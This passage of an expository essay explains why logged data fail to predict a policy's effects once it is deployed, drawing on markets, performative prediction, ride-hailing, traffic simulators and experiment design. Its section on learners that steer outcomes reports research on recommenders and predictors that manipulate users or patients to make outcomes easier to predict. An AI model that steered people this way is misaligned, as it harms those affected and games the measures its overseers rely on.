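The next table compares three ways that people or markets might respond, assuming that the policy starts with almost no reach.

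| Response | Error per case when reach doubles | Total error when reach doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Each person adjusts separately | Unchanged | 2 times as large |
| Prices follow the square-root law | 1.4 times as large | 2.8 times as large |
| Delay rises in proportion to use | 2 times as large | 4 times as large |

The conclusion can also depend on whether the error is expressed as a ratio or an absolute difference. In the Cournot simulations, the ratio of the direct effect to the global effect was higher with eight firms than with four, even though each of the eight had a smaller share of the market. The absolute difference between the two effects was slightly smaller.

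### A good trader moves the price as much as a bad one

*The "double" square-root law (2025)*, which also uses the Tokyo records, finds evidence against the explanation that an order moves the price because other traders suspect that the buyer knows something. Under that explanation, traders with better information should have more impact. The small orders that make up a large purchase appear to have no special effect compared with other orders, so the impact seems to be mechanical. If it is, large orders assembled at random from different traders' orders should follow the same law.

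If this is right, the response gap in trading depends mainly on how much a fund buys and hardly at all on how good its strategy is. In the example, buying 0.01 percent of daily volume would move the price by less than 0.02 percent, and buying 16 percent would move it by 0.67 percent, whether the strategy was brilliant or worthless.

### Actions that no log contains

A more capable program can search more widely for actions that look good in the records. For example, a shop might sell 70 items a day at a margin of $3 and ten fewer for each extra dollar of margin. A program that treats sales as fixed at 70 will choose the highest margin it can. If the shop allows margins of up to $5, the program chooses $5, forecasts a daily profit of $350 and earns $250. If the limit is $10, it chooses $10, forecasts $700 and earns nothing.

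The wider search did worse because it looked for the highest V_log, and the actions with the highest V_log also had the largest response gap. A narrower search would have protected the shop from its mistaken assumption. A program that accounted for the fall in sales would have stopped at $5 with either search.

Capability can also make new actions possible. Suppose a company's human buyers have always asked three suppliers for a quote, and a new program can ask 500 at once. Each request looks like those in the log, so an analyst who compares the two policies one request at a time may find almost no difference. But none of the suppliers in the log had to compete with 499 others or answer a buyer so unlikely to accept their quote. They might cut their prices or stop answering, and the log contains no evidence about which.

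Still, a more capable policy departs further from past practice only if it uses that capability to act differently. A program that catches 95 percent of fraudulent payments instead of 90 percent, with the same false alarms, will make the same decision as the old program on nearly every payment. Blocking payments at random would be a much bigger departure and a much worse policy.

### Success attracts imitators

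Other people have a reason to copy a policy that works well, and their copying can increase its effective reach even if its owner never expands. The finance professors David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff studied this by following stock-picking strategies after academics published them. In an early version of their work, reported by Fortune (2012), they examined 82 characteristics from 68 published studies that seemed to predict stock returns. The characteristics' predictive power fell by about 35 percent after publication.

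McLean argued that investors read the papers and began to trade on the strategies. Their trades moved prices closer to what the stocks were worth, which left less profit for the next investor.

Some decline would be likely even if nobody read the papers, because researchers tend to publish the strategies that did best in their data, and some of those were partly lucky. But the decline was especially steep for strategies involving large, frequently traded stocks, which investors can buy and sell most cheaply. Imitation would produce that pattern, and it is not obvious that luck alone would.

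The square-root law shows how imitation can make a small fund's forecast wrong. If the fund in the earlier example buys 1 percent of daily volume, it gains 0.19 percent. If 15 others copy it on the same day and the market responds to their combined purchases as it would to one order, the 16 funds lose an average of 0.15 percent. The first fund's own reach is still 1 percent of daily volume, and its records from before the others copied it would show a profitable strategy.

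### When opponents find it worth responding

People who lose out when a policy succeeds can also take countermeasures. Suppose a shopping agent saves each user $5 a month by waiting for a retailer's end-of-month discounts, and the savings come out of the retailer's profits. Switching to a less predictable discount scheme would cost the retailer $20,000 a month, so it has no reason to switch until the agent has more than 4,000 users. If a better agent saved each user $25 a month, the retailer would have reason to switch once it had more than 800 users.

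In this example, the retailer's loss is the saving per user times the number of users, so capability and reach can substitute for each other. Until the loss reaches $20,000, the records show no response, and either agent would work as well as forecast in a trial with 500 users. Once the loss reaches that amount, the discounts disappear for everyone.

Employers on Freelancer.com reacted similarly to better cover letters, but more gradually, by giving letters less weight. Responses are probably more gradual when more people have to decide, since thousands of employers revise their opinions at different times, while a single retailer changes its prices on one day.

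### How much a firm can steer its users

So far the policy's owner has not intended to change anyone's behavior. A firm may also gain by steering, which means changing people so that they become easier to predict or more profitable. Hardt and colleagues call a firm's capacity to do this its performative power:

P = maximum, over the changes the firm could make, of the average of dist(z(u), z_f(u))

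Here z(u) is participant u's current data, z_f(u) is what that data would be if the firm made change f, and dist is the distance between the two. The data might be the videos a viewer watches or the features of a seller's listing, depending on whose behavior is being studied.

P is the furthest the firm can move the data, so it can replace ε × distance in the limit on the response gap. If the log comes from the firm's current policy, the gap is at most L × P for any policy change available to the firm.

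Hardt and colleagues also prove that the performative risk of a model fitted to past data is at most 4LP higher than that of an optimal model. Each model the firm could deploy, including the one that produced the log, moves the data by at most P from where they are now, so any two models produce data at most 2P apart. The fitted model's loss is therefore at most 2LP higher on the data it produces than on the logged data. On the logged data, its loss is no higher than the optimal model's. The optimal model's loss is at most 2LP higher on the logged data than on the data it produces. Adding the two 2LP bounds gives 4LP.

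A firm with little performative power can therefore gain little from steering, and does almost as well by fitting its model to the log. A firm with a lot of power may or may not be able to gain from steering, because the limit can be far above the actual gain. In the college example, P is 0.125 and the limit is 0.5, but the optimal model improved on the fitted one by only 0.02.

### Measuring power in online search

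In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion because Google had shown its own price-comparison service in prominent boxes in search results and moved competing services down the page. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. One question in the case was how much a website's position affects how many people click on it.

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured this without Google's cooperation. More than 80 volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged the results of each search. They made about 57,000 searches over five months.

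Moving the top Google result down one place reduced clicks on it by 42 percent on average, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than 50 percent. Moving it down and also adding ads or shopping boxes above it reduced clicks by 66 percent. Google could make many other changes to its results, so these figures are only a lower bound on its power.

The experiment measured Google's influence over each search, which is separate from its reach, the number of searches its ranking affects. The estimated effect of position was larger on Bing than on Google, although the Bing estimate was less precise because the volunteers seldom used Bing. If a website gets 1,000 visits a day from the top position on Google, it loses 420 after a 42 percent reduction. With ten times as many searches, it would lose 4,200.

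Applying the results to all of Google's users also assumes no interference. A website that lost 42 percent of its visitors might cut its prices, buy advertisements or close, any of which would affect what other people find. A test with 80 volunteers is too small to cause any of this, so the effect of a permanent change for everyone could be larger or smaller than the test measured.

### Learners that find out how to steer

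A program may learn to steer outcomes without anyone intending it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested when this happens. In their simplest test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so a program that isn't steering does best by predicting zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round.

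If both numbers have a variance of 1, honest predictions have an average total squared error of 2 per round. If the program always predicts just over 0.5 for the first number, its error on that number rises to about 1.25, but its error on the second falls to zero. Its total error therefore falls from 2 to about 1.25, even though its prediction of the first number is worse.

An ordinary learning method, which adjusted each prediction to reduce its immediate error, did not learn to steer the second number to make it easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues then trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to steer the number this way scored better, so the selection process copied them. Large groups of learners often ended up steering, although the researchers had not changed how they scored predictions.

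The researchers also simulated a news site. Showing an article increased a reader's interest in similar articles, and readers who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. Within a few hundred steps, one type of reader usually dominated the audience, which made clicks easier to predict. Selection among 20 learners produced more accurate recommenders, but it also made the audience change faster and readers' interests change more.

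This experiment is the most direct evidence of a link with capability. Among recommenders with low accuracy, those trained with selection changed their readers less than ordinary ones did. Selection led to larger changes in readers only when accuracy was above 60 percent. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong learners can exploit the opportunity to steer.

The causation could also be reversed, because a recommender becomes more accurate once its audience is easier to predict. Even a simple learner can influence its environment. In another test, Q-learning was meant to maximize only its immediate reward, but in three of five runs it kept choosing an action that lowered its current reward and raised the next one. The training method mattered at least as much as the learner's ability.

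The researchers tried to prevent steering by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner would benefit from the changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

### When changes are too small to notice

The Lucas critique has less force when a policy change is what economists call modest, meaning that it gives people no reason to think the rule has changed. Suppose the minimum bank balance a lender requires varies randomly from month to month, with an average of $5,000 and a standard deviation of $200. If the minimum is $5,300 one month, it is only 1.5 standard deviations above average, so applicants would probably take it for ordinary variation and behave as they did in the records.

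If the cutoff stayed at $5,300 for six months in a row, an applicant who followed it would conclude that the lender had adopted a new rule. The average of six random months has a standard deviation of about $82, so an average of $5,300 would be 3.7 standard deviations above the expected value. A change that is modest at first can therefore become large relative to random variation if it lasts.

A powerful policy can pass this test if its owner introduces it in small steps, but the test covers only what people expect. Drivers who don't know that a navigation service has changed its rule can still crowd a road.

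### When competition limits steering

Hardt and colleagues use a model of strategic applicants to show that alternatives reduce a firm's performative power. In the model, people will spend at most the difference between what the firm's service is worth to them and what their best alternative is worth to satisfy the firm's rule. If a listing on one shopping site is worth $100 to a seller and a listing on another is worth $70, she will spend at most $30 to meet the first site's requirements. If the first site were a monopoly, she would spend up to $100. Performative power is largest when a monopoly can also set a different rule for each person.

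With two firms that offer identical services, performative power can fall to zero. Suppose two lenders compete for the same applicants, who go to whichever has the lower cutoff. Each lender lowers its cutoff to attract them until both just break even. A lender that then raised its cutoff would lose its applicants to the other, and one that lowered it further would lose money. Neither lender can profitably change how applicants behave, no matter how capable its model is.

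Real services are rarely identical, and switching often takes time or money. The result also assumes that one firm changes its rule while the other does not. Hardt and colleagues note that if all firms change their rules together, their power adds up to that of a monopoly. They are describing collusion, but firms that buy the same software could have a similar combined effect without any agreement. The relevant reach is then the software's share of decisions, not any single firm's.

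### When a capable policy anticipates the response

A policy can reduce the damage by accounting for other people's reactions. In the trading example, a fund that ignored its own effect on prices would expect to earn more the more it bought. If it used the square-root law instead, it would buy about 3 percent of daily volume to maximize its total profit. Its average extra cost would then be 0.20 percent, compared with 0.45 percent for an order of 16 percent of daily volume, and it would keep a third of the forecast gain instead of losing money.

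Greater capability would then make the response gap smaller, but a policy that anticipates responses may use them rather than avoid them. The college's optimal model had a larger gap than the model that best fit the log because it used students' responses to improve its score. A capable policy tends to reduce responses that lower its reward and increase those that raise it. Whether the people affected also benefit depends on what the reward measures.

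Some policies are meant to produce large responses. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision. When it works well, its predictions turn out to be false, just as the hospital's forecasts of readmission do.

### Weak systems with wide reach

Even a policy with little capability can have large effects if it reaches many people. A navigation service that uses one fixed rule can cause a traffic jam by sending everyone down the same road. A program that changes each user's spending by 10 cents a day shifts $100 million a day if it has a billion users. A far more persuasive program that changes each user's spending by $10 a day shifts only $10 million a day if it has a million users.

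Capability and reach tend to rise together because people adopt programs that work well, so it is hard to separate their effects by looking at successful products. If a popular program's forecasts become less accurate over time, the cause could be its growing number of users, its latest improvements or the competitors who copied it. Separating these explanations would require comparing the same program at different levels of reach, as the French researchers did, and different programs at the same level of reach.

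## What existing logs can still tell

Two cities can produce identical traffic logs and still respond differently when a navigation service sends every driver to the same road. Analysts therefore need knowledge from outside the logs to forecast a policy's value once it is deployed. OPEN, for example, assumes that the way the environment changes stays the same. Other methods require a full description of how people respond, or partial knowledge of who affects whom or how a market allocates places. Analysts who know less about the response need more variation in their logs or must consider only small policy changes.

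### A known response

The most demanding case is one where the analyst already knows how a prediction changes the outcome. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, use the example of a program that predicts whether a patient's disease will progress. A pessimistic prediction causes stress, which can make the disease worse. If p is the patient's chance of progression without any prediction, a pessimistic prediction changes it to

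(1 − a)p + a

where a, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the effect. An optimistic prediction leaves p unchanged.

Suppose a is 0.5, and a hospital has records of 1,000 patients from before it used such a program. Half had a 20 percent chance of progression and half had a 40 percent chance, so the disease progressed in 100 + 200 = 300 of them. Model A predicts remission for everyone, and model B predicts progression for the higher-risk half. On these records, A makes 300 errors and B makes 400. But if the hospital uses B, the pessimistic predictions raise the second group's risk from 40 to 70 percent, and B makes only 100 + 150 = 250 errors. A would still make 300 if the hospital used it instead.

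Kirev and colleagues correct the loss on each old record to allow for this effect. They call the average of the corrected losses the performative empirical risk.

| Prediction | Recorded outcome | Ordinary loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | Progression | 0 | 0 |
| Progression | Remission | 1 | 1 − a |
| Remission | Progression | 1 | 1 |
| Remission | Remission | 0 | 0 |

For model B, 300 records have a corrected loss of 0.5 and 100 have a loss of 1, which gives the correct total of 250. The same approach works whenever the new chance of an outcome is the old chance times one number, plus a second number, and both numbers depend only on the prediction. Another example is a forecast of heavy traffic that persuades some drivers to stay away.

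The hospital should still not adopt model B, because B makes fewer errors by causing 150 more patients to deteriorate, which is an example of steering. In experiments with very strong effects, Kirev and colleagues found that models trained on the corrected loss could reach almost perfect accuracy by predicting outcomes that the predictions made certain. A hospital that knows *a* could instead use it to forecast how many patients would deteriorate under each model.

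The accuracy of the correction depends on how well the analyst knows the response. Model B makes fewer errors than A only if a is above one-third. If medical studies show only that a is between 0.2 and 0.5, the hospital can't tell which model would be more accurate, however many old records it has. Kirev and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose the analyst knows only an interval containing each constant, and the lengths of the intervals add up to ε. Even with unlimited records, the model that minimizes the corrected loss can have a performative risk up to 2ε above the lowest possible, or up to ε if she uses the midpoint of each interval. In the worst case, no algorithm can guarantee an excess below ε/4.

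The tests used real credit and census data but simulated the response. They show that the correction works when the analyst knows the response, but not that analysts often know it.

### Records of past predictions

An analyst can sometimes estimate how people respond to predictions, provided the logs include the old model's predictions. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proposes fitting a second model that predicts the outcome from a person's features and the prediction they received. To evaluate a new model, the analyst replaces the old predictions with the new ones and uses the second model to calculate the expected outcomes.

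Suppose students' exam scores average 0.6 times their earlier grade plus 0.4 times the score a program predicts for them. The old program always predicted a score equal to the grade, so students with a grade of 60 scored 60 on average. These records fit the true formula, but they would fit equally well if only grades or only predictions mattered. A new program that predicts ten points more for everyone would raise the average score by four points, but a forecast based on these records could be anything from no change to a ten-point rise.

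More records would not help separate the influence of the grade from that of the prediction, because the two never differ. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues ran a similar simulation, in which the second model attributed everything to the predictions and did worse than a model that ignored them. They describe three situations in which the analyst can separate the two influences.

The simplest case is a program that adds random noise to its predictions. If some students with a grade of 60 see a prediction of 55 and others see 65, their average scores will be 58 and 62. Dividing the four-point difference in scores by the ten-point difference in predictions gives the correct effect of 0.4. Even a small amount of noise was enough in simulations with 200,000 records. The estimate needs no assumption about the shape of the effect, but it covers only predictions that the old program could have given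 to that kind of student. Some organizations can't add noise. A lender, for example, may not be allowed to assign interest rates at random.

If a program gives students labels instead of scores, its logs can show how the label affects students near the cutoff. Suppose it labels students with grades below 60 "at risk". Students with 59 and 61 are nearly alike but get different labels, so a jump in exam scores at 60 measures the effect of the label. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. To apply the result to a student with a grade of 40, the analyst has to assume that the label affects that student as much as it affects students near the cutoff.

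The last situation depends on the old model being more complicated than the process it predicts. If exam scores would rise in a straight line with grades without the predictions, but the program's predictions follow a curve, then any curve in the exam scores must come from the predictions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues consider this situation common because modern models are complex. This situation is the hardest of the three to rely on, because grades might themselves have a curved effect, which would look the same in the records.

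The method assumes that people don't change their features in response to the model, so it doesn't cover applicants who rewrite their cover letters. It also assumes that one person's prediction doesn't affect anyone else, which is false if a high predicted score helps one student win a scholarship that another then loses. In the simulations, its errors grew as the new model moved further from the old one, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend using the method only to guide small updates.

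### Interference between neighboring regions

If we know who can affect whom, we can evaluate some policies despite interference. *A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Off-Policy Evaluation in Two-Sided Markets* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2022) studies a ride-hailing company that divides a city into regions and decides, in each period, where to pay drivers a subsidy. A subsidy draws drivers from neighboring regions, and they are still in their new locations when the next period begins.

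The log contains the number of drivers and ride orders in every region and period, along with the subsidies and the revenue. To keep the weights manageable, Shi and colleagues use an exposure mapping. They assume that a region's results depend only on its own subsidy and conditions and on the averages among its neighbors. They reason that a driver can get no further than a neighboring region within one period.

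Suppose a city has 25 regions, and every hour the old policy flipped a fair coin for each region to decide whether to subsidize it. The new policy would subsidize a certain region and two of its four neighbors. The old policy's subsidies match the new policy's in all 25 regions about once in 33.5 million hours. They match on that region's own subsidy and its neighbors' average with probability 1/2 × 6/16 = 3/16, which is about 63 hours in two weeks.

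In those hours, the drivers are still where the old policy left them. The estimator therefore needs a second weight, which measures how much more or less often the new policy would produce the same local conditions than the old policy did. A neural network estimates these weights by requiring them to be consistent from one hour to the next. If the weights are right for one hour, applying the new policy's actions in that hour must lead to the weighted conditions of the next.

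Shi and colleagues also fit a model of each region's future revenue, use it to make an initial forecast, and then adjust that forecast by the weighted average of the model's errors. This "doubly robust" estimator converges to the right answer if either the weights or the revenue model is correct. It estimates the average long-run revenue with drivers where the new policy would put them, which is V_dep as long as the recorded conditions capture everything the policy changes.

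In a simulated city with 25 regions, the estimator was more accurate than one that ignored neighbors. A version that tried to account for every region separately had a mean squared error above 1,000, although the true values were between about 55 and 60. Shi and colleagues also simulated an eight-region city based on a real company's experiment, because they could not use the confidential data directly. The estimator was the most accurate in most of these tests.

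The neighborhood assumption is partly testable. If it holds, data on distant regions should not improve a forecast of a region's next conditions that already uses data on the region and its neighbors. In the eight-region simulations, the test rejected the assumption 3 to 10 percent of the time, depending on the region, when chance alone would produce about 5 percent. But the simulated drivers moved between neighboring regions by design, so this is weak evidence about real drivers, who might cross several regions in half an hour on a fast road.

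The estimator also assumes that drivers' responses to a subsidy stay the same. A subsidy that appears at random may attract only drivers who are already nearby. If the company always subsidized the same region, drivers might start their shifts there or come from another city. Records from the coin-flip experiment would contain no examples of either response.

### Small reforms in a market with fixed places

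To forecast the effect of the new tomato seed, the analyst had to know how strongly farmers and shoppers responded to prices. Arkhangelsky and Rutgers (2025), in *Evaluating Local Policies in Centralized Markets*, show that an analyst doesn't need this information in a market where a known rule allocates a fixed number of places. Records from one such market under one policy are enough to estimate the total effect of expanding that policy slightly.

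A hypothetical training program has 3,400 places and 10,000 applicants, and admits those with the highest test scores. A charity coaches a randomly chosen fifth of the applicants for the test. Coached applicants later earn $2,000 a year more than uncoached applicants, but coaching also helps them take places that would otherwise have gone to others.

The applicants who lose their places are those just above the cutoff. Comparing people just above it with people just below it shows how much a place is worth to them, say $3,000 a year. The analyst subtracts this amount from the earnings of everyone who was admitted:

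adjusted outcome = own outcome − (value of a place at the cutoff) × (1 if admitted, 0 if not)

| | Coached | Not coached | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average earnings | $32,000 | $30,000 | $2,000 |
| Share admitted | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Average adjusted outcome | $30,500 | $29,100 | $1,400 |

Coaching another 100 people therefore raises average earnings among all 10,000 applicants by about $14, compared with an unadjusted estimate of $20. The analyst can use the same adjusted outcomes to evaluate other small reforms, such as moving some coaching from one group of applicants to another.

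She doesn't need to know how far the cutoff will rise, because one person loses a place for each extra person who gains one. The cutoff rises further when fewer applicants have scores near it, but the rise excludes the same number of people.

This reasoning fails for a large expansion. If the charity coached everyone, the cutoff might rise so far that applicants who had been well above it would lose their places. The program has always admitted people with such scores, so the records don't show whether losing a place would cost them, say, $1,000 or $10,000 a year. Arkhangelsky and Rutgers conclude that anyone who forecasts the effect of a large reform from such records is extrapolating. Their result can still be used to check a more ambitious model, which should at least reproduce the $14 effect of the small expansion.

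The result also depends on knowing the admission rule exactly and having complete application data. It assumes that applicants have no reason to change their applications when others change theirs, and that coached applicants don't share what they learn. Arkhangelsky and Rutgers prove what an analyst could learn from unlimited data, but leave open how to calculate margins of error from a limited sample.

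### Past surprises in policy

Old records sometimes contain accidental experiments. A central bank usually sets interest rates by a fairly regular rule but occasionally surprises people by departing from it. According to the Lucas critique, an economist may learn little about a new rule from these surprises, because people respond to them believing the old rule is still in force. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, show that an economist can overcome this problem by combining several kinds of surprise.

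Their main assumption is that households and firms care about the interest rates they expect, but not why they expect them. A set of surprises that creates the same expectations as a new rule would then have the same effects.

For example, suppose an oil shock raises inflation by 4 percentage points this year and 2 points next year. The old rule raises the interest rate by 1.5 times the rise in inflation, so by 6 points and then 3. An economist wants to know what would have happened if the bank had raised the rate by twice the rise in inflation. From past surprises, she has estimated two effects:

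- An unexpected rise of 1 point in this year's rate lowers this year's inflation by 0.5 points.
- An unexpected announcement that next year's rate will be 1 point higher lowers inflation by 1 point this year and 0.5 points next year.

She then looks for an immediate surprise of size m and an announcement of size n that together make the new rule hold in both years:

this year: 6 + m = 2 × (4 − 0.5m − n)

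next year: 3 + n = 2 × (2 − 0.5n)

The solution is m = n = 0.5. The first row of the table shows the old rule and the second shows this solution. All figures are percentage-point changes caused by the oil shock and the bank's response.

| | Rate this year | Rate next year | Inflation this year | Inflation next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| New rule, expected from the start | 6.5 | 3.5 | 3.25 | 1.75 |
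| New rule, through a new surprise each year | 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.75 |

The last row follows an earlier method that Christopher Sims and Tao Zha proposed in 1995, which uses only the immediate kind of surprise and repeats it every year. The interest rate is again twice the rise in inflation in both years, but this year people don't expect next year's higher rate. Inflation this year is therefore 3.5 points higher instead of 3.25, and the 0.25-point difference is the effect of expectations that Lucas warned about.

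The economist doesn't need a model of how households and firms make decisions, but she needs a lot of evidence about surprises. An exact answer requires a separate kind of surprise for every future period that matters, and economists have measured only a few. McKay and Wolf therefore choose the combination of available surprises that comes closest to satisfying the new rule. They used two well-known series of surprises in US interest rates, one with short-lived effects on rates and one with more gradual effects, to examine how the economy would respond to a fall in the productivity of investment under five alternative policies. They reproduced four of the policies quite accurately, including a target for total spending in the economy, but could not reproduce a constant interest rate accurately.

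McKay and Wolf answer Lucas for a large family of economic models, but not for some of his own examples. In his model of inflation, the policy rule affects how firms interpret a price rise as well as the interest rates they expect. The method also assumes that effects are proportional to the size of a surprise, so it is better suited to comparing responses to a temporary shock than to evaluating a permanent change, such as raising the inflation target from 2 to 4 percent.

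An organization other than a central bank could apply the same idea if people respond only to what they expect a policy to do, and if it has records of both unexpected changes and advance announcements. A lender whose records contain only unannounced changes in its cutoff could make only the kind of forecast in the last row of the table.

### Replayed and simulated traffic

An analyst who can't write the response as a formula may try to simulate it. Developers of self-driving cars often test a planner, the program that chooses the car's path, on recordings of real traffic. In the simplest version, called log replay, every other vehicle repeats its recorded movements whatever the test car does. If the test car slows down where the original driver did not, the vehicle behind may drive into it.

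*AETHER* (2026) measures how often this happens. Four planners drove through the same scenes, first with replayed traffic and then with simulated vehicles that react to the car. Under replay, 39 to 47 percent of the runs ended in a collision. Most collisions were not the planner's fault, and nearly all of those were rear-end collisions. In 656 matched pairs of runs, reactive traffic reduced the collisions that were not the planner's fault from 195 to 9. Collisions that were the planner's fault rose from 113 to 139, but the increase was not statistically significant.

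The four planners kept the same ranking, although the differences between planners adjacent in the ranking were too small to be reliable. Replay may therefore be good enough to compare planners roughly, even when it greatly overstates how often they crash.

Some rankings change even when other vehicles do not react, because a car has to deal with the results of its own earlier movements. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) compares planners before and after their developers optimized them further, using two tests in which the other vehicles did not react. The optimized versions of ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive scored better than the originals in an open-loop test, which scores a planned path without letting the car's actions change what it meets next. They scored worse when the cars carried out their plans in replayed traffic, where the smaller ReCogDrive model improved in 62 scenes and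 got worse in 167. Another planner, TOAD, scored slightly lower in the open-loop test after optimization, but in replayed traffic it improved in 138 scenes and got worse in 51.

The choice of reactive traffic also affects the results. Many simulations use vehicles that follow simple rules, such as keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces them with vehicles that learned to drive from recorded traffic, and planners that had also learned from data then did comparatively better. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) describes this result and a similar study by Hagedorn and colleagues, who found that rule-based traffic had made planners look better than they were, by amounts that varied enough to change their ranking. The 2026 paper also identifies a scoring problem that requires better measures,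 even when the traffic is realistic. Some measures reward a car for staying close to the human driver's recorded path, so they penalize a planner that drives well but differently.

### What would validate the simulated reactions?

A model that closely matches the log may still react poorly when events depart from it. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) tested traffic models on how closely they reproduced recorded driving and how they reacted when the test car left its recorded path. The model MTR reproduced the recorded movements less accurately than the model CTG but had fewer collisions with the test car when it had to react. All the learned models did much better than replaying the log, but those trained to imitate the log had markedly more collisions once the test car departed from it, because they faced situations unlike their training data.

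Unrealistic reactions could also reduce collisions, since simulated drivers who always brake in time would make a reckless planner look safe. *AETHER* does not establish whether its reactive traffic behaves like real traffic.

*ReactDrive* (2026) uses human judgment to evaluate its simulations, since recordings can't show how other drivers would have reacted to a maneuver that never happened. People watched pairs of simulated videos with the same starting scene and maneuver, and chose the one in which the other vehicles reacted more plausibly. They preferred ReactDrive to its competitors in 96 percent of 623 comparisons. This is good evidence that its simulated reactions look more natural. But a viewer can't easily judge whether drivers would brake in 60 percent of such cases or 90 percent, and a collision rate may depend on that difference.

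Recordings contain many real reactions to braking and merging, which developers can hold back from training and use as a test. But human drivers choose when to brake or merge partly based on the traffic around them. A driver may merge only when the car behind has already left room, so a model trained on such cases could overestimate how readily other drivers make room for a planner that merges without checking. This is the confounding problem again. Maneuvers that a test driver makes at randomly chosen moments would provide stronger evidence.

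Even a simulator that passed this test would cover only the first few seconds of a response. If people learn that self-driving cars always stop for them, they may begin to step into the road more often, and recordings made before the cars were common could not show how often. Demiroglu reports a related warning from the economists Cowan and Foray that simulated economies can give misleading forecasts of a policy's effects, because their results depend on chance and on the history of each run.

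## Experiments and gradual release

When old logs can't show how people will respond to a new policy, an organization can run an experiment to observe their responses. An ordinary randomized trial is often not enough, because treated and untreated people share a market, and both are affected by how it responds to a partial release. Other designs get closer to full release by randomizing groups, periods or prices, but each needs its own assumption about how far effects spread and how long they last.

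### Treating whole groups

Cluster randomization assigns the same policy to whole groups, such as towns, schools or sets of similar rental listings. If people affect only others in their own group, treated groups show what happens when everyone has the policy and untreated groups show what happens when no one does, so comparing them estimates the global effect. At Airbnb, this design reduced the estimated effect of a higher fee by about a fifth.

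The estimate is biased if effects cross group boundaries, for example because people shop in a neighboring town. Using larger groups reduces this spillover but leaves fewer groups to compare. An experiment with 20 towns of 5,000 people each has only 20 independent assignments, so a factory closure in one town could noticeably change the result.

Online platforms can create separate groups by letting some viewers see only some creators. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how this separation alone affects a large video platform. All the groups had the same recommendation program, so there was no treatment effect. In a group with 10 percent of viewers, reducing the share of creators from 70 to 10 percent lowered the time spent on new, unfamiliar content by 12.3 percent. In a group with 2 percent of viewers and 2 percent of creators, that time fell by 29.8 percent.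 The effects on total viewing were about a tenth as large, but experiments on creators often aim to measure viewing of new content.

Shen and colleagues attribute the loss to the smaller choice of videos, since the best of 100 candidates is usually worse than the best of 1,000. In their model, the percentage loss stays about the same as a platform adds videos if a few videos suit a viewer far better than the rest, but it shrinks if there is a limit to how well any video can suit her.

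If using small groups worsens outcomes equally for the treated and untreated groups, the difference between them may still be correct. But a program that is good at finding unusual videos has fewer to find in a small group, so its advantage there may differ from its advantage on the full platform.

Platforms that can't separate their users can still choose which side of the market to randomize. *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms* (Johari, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows that randomizing customers gives unbiased estimates when customers are very scarce, because they then hardly compete for listings, and that randomizing listings does so when listings are very scarce. The paper also proposes randomizing both sides, which can be unbiased at both extremes and has relatively little bias in between.

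### Alternating a whole market

A switchback experiment divides time into blocks and randomly chooses one policy for the whole market in each block. It is meant to estimate how outcomes would differ if the new policy, rather than the old one, were used for the whole experiment. Everyone in the market has the same policy at any time, so treated and untreated people do not compete with each other.

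The main source of bias is carryover from earlier blocks. Suppose a new dispatch rule would eventually give a delivery company 10 more orders an hour, but each hour the market moves only half the remaining distance toward its new level. The table shows the average estimate from a two-week experiment.

| Design | Estimated effect | Number of blocks |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour blocks | 5.0 | 336 |
| Four-hour blocks | 7.7 | 84 |
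| Four-hour blocks, ignoring the first two hours of each | 9.1 | 84 |

Longer blocks reduce the bias but leave fewer independent assignments, and ignoring the first hours also discards half the data.

*Clustered Switchback Designs for Experimentation Under Spatio-temporal Interference* (Jia, Kallus and Yu, 2023) analyzes a combination of the two designs that randomizes each region separately in each block. The delivery company DoorDash uses this design for promotions. With 25 regions and 40 blocks, it produces 1,000 assignments, compared with 40 in a citywide switchback. If the regions barely affect one another, the typical error is about one-fifth as large. If drivers often cross between regions, much of that advantage disappears.

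### When spillovers and time trends coincide

During an experiment, demand may rise for unrelated reasons while drivers move around and affect different people. *Experimentation Under Non-stationary Interference* (Jia, Frazier and colleagues, 2025) extends the combined design to this case. At the start of each block, the company sorts drivers into new groups, perhaps by location, and randomly chooses a policy for each group. A driver keeps that policy for the whole block, even if she leaves the area.

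Most blocks then contain both policies, so an evening rise in demand affects both treated and untreated drivers. A switchback of the whole city could by chance use the new policy on most busy evenings, in which case its estimate would include the difference in demand.

The analyst uses a driver's result only if that driver and everyone who could affect the driver have had the same policy for the last r hours. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the remaining bias is at most e^(−r/t), where t measures how long earlier conditions keep affecting results. If t is one hour, requiring three hours limits the bias to 0.05. A longer requirement reduces the number of usable results.

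Changing connections also affect the margin of error. Two drivers who worked near each other in the morning may have similar results because the same group's policy affected both. The paper proves that this similarity fades exponentially after they last worked near each other, so an analyst doesn't have to treat them as connected all day.

The proof holds however demand changes, but only if drivers' connections change independently of the treatment. A subsidy that draws drivers into a treated area violates this condition, because the policy itself changes who affects whom.

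### Small random price changes

When a market is too connected to divide, an experimenter can make small random changes to the prices each person faces. Munro and colleagues combine this with an ordinary trial. One coin flip decides whether a person receives the treatment, and another decides whether she faces a slightly higher or lower price.

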